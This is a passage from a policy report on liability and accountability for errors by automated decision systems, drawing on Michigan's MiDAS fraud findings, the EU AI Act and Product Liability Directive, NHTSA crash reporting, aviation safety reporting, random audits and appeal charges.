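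Employers usually have to pay for their employees' negligence at work, so a junior reviewer will rarely owe the damages herself. She can still lose her job, and blaming her may persuade a court or regulator that the fault was hers alone, even if she had twenty seconds for each case and no access to the evidence. To prevent that, a court would have to ask whether the deployer gave its reviewers a realistic chance of catching the error.

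### Michigan's false fraud findings

Public bodies often have legal immunity, which can keep s near zero however careless they are. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud. The magazine Undark reported in 2020 that MiDAS had made 40,195 fraud findings on its own by August 2015, and that 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589 findings that involved staff, 44% were wrong. Staff may have prevented errors, or they may have worked on cases where fraud was more likely to begin with.

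According to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910 in benefits, penalties and interest. He challenged the finding on time through the agency's website. The state's hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which seized his tax refund in June 2015. That September, the agency looked at the information he had submitted and declared its findings "null and void". It later returned the money.

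Bauserman and others sued for damages over the seizure of their property without proper notice or a hearing. The agency argued that the state's benefits law already gave them a remedy. In July 2022, the court rejected this argument by four votes to three, because a benefits appeal could not compensate them for the violation of their constitutional rights. It held that people can claim damages from the state for such violations unless the constitution assigns enforcement to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy.

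The state is also liable for its employees' violations, even when they depart from official policy. In a separate opinion, the court ruled that governmental immunity was no defence, according to *Michigan*, a guide from the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm. Two of the three dissenters objected that only the legislature may create a right to damages. The third would have applied an older test, under which the claim would have failed.

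The decision allowed the case to continue but awarded nothing. It could have covered as many as 40,000 people, and the lawsuit was already seven years old, according to Michigan Public's *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek* (2022). One of the three named plaintiffs had already lost his claim because he sued more than six months after the agency first took his property. In October 2022 the state agreed to settle for $20 million, or $500 each if 40,000 people shared it equally.

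The agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases alone in 2015, before the ruling, so the ruling cannot have caused that change, although the early lawsuits may have helped. The ruling also does not bind other governments. In the same year as the ruling, the US Supreme Court nearly ended similar claims under the federal constitution, as the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) explains.

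### What European law covers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defective products, including software and AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove.

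The Directive would do little for most of the people in this report. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, except where the property or data is used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, so if a bank wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person cannot claim the cost of borrowing elsewhere. Discrimination alone does not create a claim either.

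It also mostly leaves out deployers. The manufacturer is liable first, and importers and some sellers can be liable too. A hospital that only uses a diagnostic system is not liable. But a deployer may count as a manufacturer if it builds its own system, or substantially modifies someone else's and then supplies it or puts it into use.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have applied more directly to deployers. If a victim proved that a deployer had failed to monitor a high-risk system, courts could in some cases have presumed that this failure caused the harmful output. The European Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and Bauer notes that it has no successor.

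Victims can still sue under national negligence law. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority, and a breach may help victims prove carelessness. However, these duties have been postponed to December 2027 for most such systems. Victims can also claim against deployers for financial loss and distress under data protection law, but they must show that the deployer broke that law, and a wrong decision is not always a breach.

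### American law and proposals

In the United States, victims mostly rely on older laws. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that patients have sued health insurers over claims that AI improperly denied them care. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence while standards of reasonable care are still unsettled. Another law professor, Anat Lior, said courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a driverless car runs a red light.

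Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system, including deployers, from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim must still prove the rest of her case. California's law on frontier models leaves out liability for harm and relies on disclosure and penalties, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* explains. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required deployers to take reasonable care against discrimination by high-risk systems, but only the state attorney general could enforce it.

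Congress is concentrating on developers. The draft SAFE AI Act would create a regulator to evaluate advanced AI models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Violations would bring civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Such penalties normally go to the government, not to victims. The CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act, in congress.wiki's copy, would generally require someone alleging a defective design to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk.

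These proposals might improve the systems that agencies and banks buy, but they would give deployers little new reason to check their decisions. De Chiara and colleagues' model suggests that deployers would check less if liability moved from them to developers.

### The case against wider liability

Liability can discourage organisations from using systems that help people. Suppose doctors at a hospital harm 100 patients in every 10,000 through misdiagnosis, and AI would reduce this to 60. The system keeps a record of its advice, so all 60 victims could prove their cases, whereas only half of the 100 could without it. The hospital would pay 60 claims with the AI and 50 without it, so it saves money by refusing the system, even though 40 more patients are harmed.

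Holding human and AI-assisted decisions to the same legal standard would reduce this problem, unless AI errors remained easier to prove than human errors. Better records of human decisions would help. Making the developer liable does not fully solve the problem either. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, a user who worries about his reputation may refuse a useful system because he knows he will not bother to check it if the developer pays for its errors.

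Damages also use money that could have gone to prevention, and when a public body pays, the money comes from taxpayers. A negligence rule limits this cost, and Calo thinks it can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as he says it has in computer security. But negligence leaves the victims of a carefully run system without compensation. A government could pay them from a public fund, but this would not make the deployer check any better unless the fund charged it for its errors.

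## Reporting, audit and appeal rules

Making deployers pay for errors works only if someone finds the errors. A woman who never learns that an automated decision about her was wrong cannot sue, and a public fund cannot charge a deployer for a mistake nobody recorded. Incident reports inform someone with power over the system about known errors, random audits find errors that nobody noticed, and appeals correct individual cases. Any of the three can also produce paperwork without changing any decisions.

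### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automation. Its order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in some conditions, as in a robotaxi, and *Level 2* systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays attentive.

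NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current crash-reporting rules. A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash and either someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or the crash involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the company must also report within five days any crash that led to a tow, and must report many less serious crashes by the middle of the following month.

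Companies have little discretion to leave a crash unreported. They must report an alleged crash even if they have not verified it, whether they learn of it from the vehicle's data, a customer, a lawsuit or a newspaper.

NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month without personal details. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies can also ask it to withhold the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was in conditions it was designed for, and the description of what happened. An outsider would want this information to work out whether the software was at fault.

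The agency expects about 9,600 reports a year, including updates, each taking roughly two hours of staff time. It says Level 2 reports have "informed numerous NHTSA investigations" but doesn't list the recalls or software changes that followed.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA under the order left out the dragging. About five weeks after the crash, the company recalled the software in 950 cars. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA over its reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false one. The order gave the government a way to punish concealment, but the recall probably had more to do with video of the crash and California's earlier suspension of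 Cruise's driverless permits.

More recent interventions are also hard to trace to the reports. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) describes an investigation into driver-assistance software after five crashes into stopped vehicles. NHTSA also uses complaints and news stories to decide what to investigate, so company reports may not have prompted this investigation. In July 2026, the agency's head told self-driving companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (Claims Journal, 2026). The reports would miss much of that pattern because, under the order, a robotaxi blocking an ambulance is not a crash unless it contributes to a collision.

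The counts can also make a careful manufacturer look worse than a careless one. Some cars send crash data to their manufacturer almost at once, while other manufacturers may hear of a crash only if the owner tells them. Companies don't have to report how many miles their vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025. The law firm Sidley wrote in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the change "significantly eases" some of the duties. Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to declare, and NHTSA's estimate of the yearly work fell from 31,319 hours to 19,208. In 2026 the agency also turned down requests to require independent verification and reports of near misses. It argued that both would add work and that verification would delay urgent information. That argument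 is fair for an early-warning system, but without independent verification NHTSA has to catch omissions itself by comparing company reports with police reports, complaints and the news.

A similar rule for benefits or credit would need a different trigger, because a wrongful refusal causes no visible damage. The rule could require deployers to report every decision that they or a tribunal reverses. Australia's tribunal must now publish its significant rulings, and the CFPB's complaint database let outsiders see some credit reporting errors, but both depend on someone complaining first.

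### Confidential reports in aviation

Aviation collects many reports of near misses because it promises not to punish the people who send them. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

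Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, a pilot who makes a mistake reports it to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend her licence. NASA removes identifying details and warns others about the hazard. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation some other way, it will usually waive the penalty as long as she reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

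Denmark's experience suggests that fear of punishment suppresses many reports. In 2001 Denmark introduced a law that kept reports confidential and protected air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes. Naviair, the national air traffic control company, received about 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft passing too close to each other rose from at most 15 a year to between 40 and 50. The incidents themselves are unlikely to have tripled in a year, so most had probably gone unreported before the law.

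Reporting more incidents does not by itself improve safety. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but better aircraft, training and equipment contributed along with incident reporting. Hospitals have had less success with it. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general estimated that hospital reporting systems captured only about 14% of the events that harmed patients, and found that the reports led to few changes in policy or practice.

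Strong liability can discourage honest reports. Suppose a deployer owes £500 for an error, and the victim has a one in ten chance of discovering it without help. Keeping quiet costs the deployer £50 on average, while reporting the error costs £500. To make reporting cheaper, a court would have to add a penalty of more than £4,500 whenever a concealed error was discovered.

Aviation eases this conflict by protecting the employee's licence without protecting the airline from lawsuits. A benefits agency could do the same by promising not to discipline caseworkers who report their own mistakes, while still compensating the claimants. But a pilot also wants hazards fixed because she could die in a crash. A caseworker faces no comparable risk, so immunity alone may bring in fewer reports.

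### Audits of random samples

Neither kind of report includes errors that nobody noticed, and appeal figures don't either. If an agency refuses 10,000 people, 2% of them appeal and half of those win, the tribunal has found 100 wrong refusals. Even if the tribunal decided every case correctly, we can't calculate the agency's true error rate from these figures without knowing what share of the wrongly refused people appealed.

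| Share of wrongly refused people who appealed | Wrong refusals in total | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 1% |
| 50% | 200 | 2% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 2% | 5,000 | 50% |

All four rows have the same 200 appeals and 100 wins. To tell them apart, someone has to check cases that nobody appealed. Suppose an auditor picks 400 of those 9,800 cases at random and finds that 40 were wrong, or 10%. That implies about 980 more wrong refusals, for an overall error rate of about 11%. With a sample this size, the true rate is probably between 8% and 14%.

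In the running example, a deployer that counted only lost appeals as errors would estimate its error rate at 1% and the value of a check at £4. Because a check costs £5, it would decide not to check, even if it bore the whole cost of its errors. At the audited error rate, a check is worth about £43.

In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people, insurers refuse some of the treatments that doctors ask them to approve in advance. According to the health research group KFF, patients and doctors appealed about 10% of these refusals in 2022, and insurers reversed more than 80% of those. The health department's inspector general had reviewers examine a random sample of 250 refusals from one week in 2019, and they found that 13% of the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. Treating the reversal rate as the error rate would therefore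 have overstated errors about sixfold, though the figures come from different years and an appeal can succeed because of new documents.

The best evidence that audits change behaviour comes from settings without automated decisions. In an Indonesian experiment, Benjamin Olken (2007) had officials tell some villages that government auditors would definitely examine their road project, which raised the chance of an audit from about 4% to 100%. Unexplained spending fell by about eight percentage points. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their work, the auditors became far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories cut their pollution.

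Both experiments studied people with something to hide, so audits may affect honest mistakes differently. Still, the Gujarat result is a strong reason not to let a deployer pick its own auditor. Audit findings also need consequences. Food stamp reviewers already sample refusals, but states pay nothing for the wrongful refusals that reviewers find.

Even an independent auditor would miss some errors, such as refusing a borrower who would have repaid. An auditor who relies on the same records as the original decision will repeat any mistake in them. Someone auditing the Minab target list against the military's own database would have found the school listed as a military building.

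### Automatic review and continued payment

An audit estimates how many decisions are wrong but leaves most of them uncorrected, while automatic review corrects cases without waiting for the affected person to complain. In the United States, federal law requires the Social Security Administration to review at least half of state agencies' decisions to grant disability benefits before they take effect. The law has no equivalent rule for refusals, although the agency samples some. Most of the changes these reviews make save the government money.

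If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects a patient's appeal, it must send the case to an outside reviewer, even if she does nothing more. But she has to make the first appeal herself, and about nine in ten refusals are never appealed. Reviewing every refusal without waiting for an appeal would cover those cases too, but it would cost far more. A deployer could limit the expense by reviewing only the refusals that do the most harm or that its system is least sure about.

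Continuing to pay someone until the decision is final protects her while she waits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer a hearing before it cuts off welfare. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it declined to require a hearing before disability benefits are cut off. The court weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government. These factors correspond roughly to H, p × m and k in the checking condition. The agency's own cost share, s, does not appear because the court was asking what was fair to both sides, not what suited the agency.

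Continued payment also gives the agency a reason to decide quickly. Suppose an agency investigates 1,000 families who each receive £45 a week, and half of the families are ineligible. If the agency stops payments before it decides, each week of delay leaves the eligible families £22,500 short in total and costs the agency nothing. If it keeps paying until it decides, each week costs it £22,500 in payments to ineligible families, some of which it may never recover.

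Justice Hugo Black's dissent in *Goldberg* warned that governments would respond by investigating people much longer before granting them benefits. Claimants may also decline continued payments if they would have to repay them after losing. There is little evidence on whether the rule makes first decisions more accurate. HMRC kept paying families during its second round of Child Benefit enquiries, but it also restored the early payroll check, so the two effects are hard to separate.

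### Charging agencies for the appeals they lose

An agency that loses an appeal usually pays only what it already owed. In 2011 the Administrative Justice and Tribunals Council, a British watchdog, proposed that departments help fund tribunals according to how many appeals they lost. It described this as making the polluter pay. The government abolished the council in 2013 and did not adopt such a general charge.

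The United States has had a partial version since 1981, when the Equal Access to Justice Act began making federal agencies pay the legal fees of many people who beat them in court, unless the agency's position was "substantially justified". The Social Security Administration pays thousands of these awards a year, yet courts send back around half of the disability refusals they review. The awards total tens of millions of dollars, which the agency can easily absorb in an administrative budget of roughly $14 billion. The share sent back also covers only the few refusals that reach court, so it could stay high even if first decisions had improved.

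Medicare's *recovery auditors* lose money more directly when their findings are overturned. These private contractors look for payments that hospitals and doctors should not have received, and keep roughly a tenth of what they recover as commission. If a hospital wins its appeal, the contractor must return the commission. That removes the gain from a wrong finding but adds no penalty, much as the Australian government's refunds did after Robodebt. In 2010 and 2011, providers appealed only about 6% of the overpayments that contractors identified, and won 44% of those appeals. A contractor with a doubtful finding could therefore expect to keep its commission most of the time.

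Medicare later required the contractors to keep the share of findings overturned at the first level of appeal below 10%. Disputes declined, but Medicare had also restricted how many claims contractors could review and settled hundreds of thousands of old appeals, so the stricter rule may not have caused the decline.

Penalising lost appeals can also distort decisions. In England, the government can let developers bypass a local council if inspectors overturn more than 10% of its decisions on large building projects. Only applicants, not neighbours, can appeal, so a council can protect itself by approving doubtful projects.

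An agency can also reduce its bill by making appeals harder. In the example of 10,000 refusals, a £500 charge for each of the 100 appeals the agency loses comes to £50,000, or about 9% of the harm from all 1,080 errors. Discouraging half of the appeals would halve that charge. A charge based on the random audit would avoid this problem, because the estimated number of errors would stay about the same even if fewer people appealed. Nobody appears to have tried this for wrongful refusals.

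### The EU AI Act's duties on deployers

The European Union's AI Act combines several of these designs for "high-risk" uses of AI, which include hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Many of the rules for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them.

| Duty | What it requires | Start date for these uses |
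|---|---|---|
| Human oversight and monitoring | Assign trained staff with enough authority and support; watch for risks and suspend the system if they appear; keep logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| Impact assessment | Before first use, describe who could suffer harm, how staff will oversee the system and what will happen if things go wrong | 2 December 2027 |
| Serious incidents, deployer | Tell the developer and the authorities | 2 December 2027 |
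| Serious incidents, developer | Report to the national authority, normally within 15 days | 2 August 2026, on paper |
| Explanation | On request, explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, on paper |

The last two duties are not in the part of the Act that the Omnibus delayed. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the Omnibus keeps the original dates for duties it does not address. But both duties apply to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether a refused borrower can already insist on an explanation. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* adds that the Commission has not published its final guidance on serious incidents and that several countries have not yet named the authorities that will supervise some systems.

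Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. If a bank's scoring system is already in use by December 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply until someone significantly changes its design. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make such systems comply. Both exemptions give deployers a reason to keep an old system, even if a newer one would make fewer errors.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty that was already in force. Deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to support their staff's learning.

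According to the German engineering association VDE, the impact assessment applies to public bodies, private providers of public services and, for certain decisions, banks and insurers. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessments and requires the EU's AI Office to provide a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool. This will save work but make it easier to complete an assessment without learning anything. HMRC's advance assessment of its Child Benefit checks, for instance, did not prevent the wrongful suspensions.

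The term "serious incident" is also narrow. It covers death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A wrongly refused loan would count only if the refusal broke such a law, for example by discriminating, and the bank would first have to discover the breach.

The main duties have not taken effect, so nobody can yet say whether they change decisions. New York City's experience with a similar law is discouraging. Since 2023 the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit for bias. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Employers can decide whether their tools fall under the law, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt.
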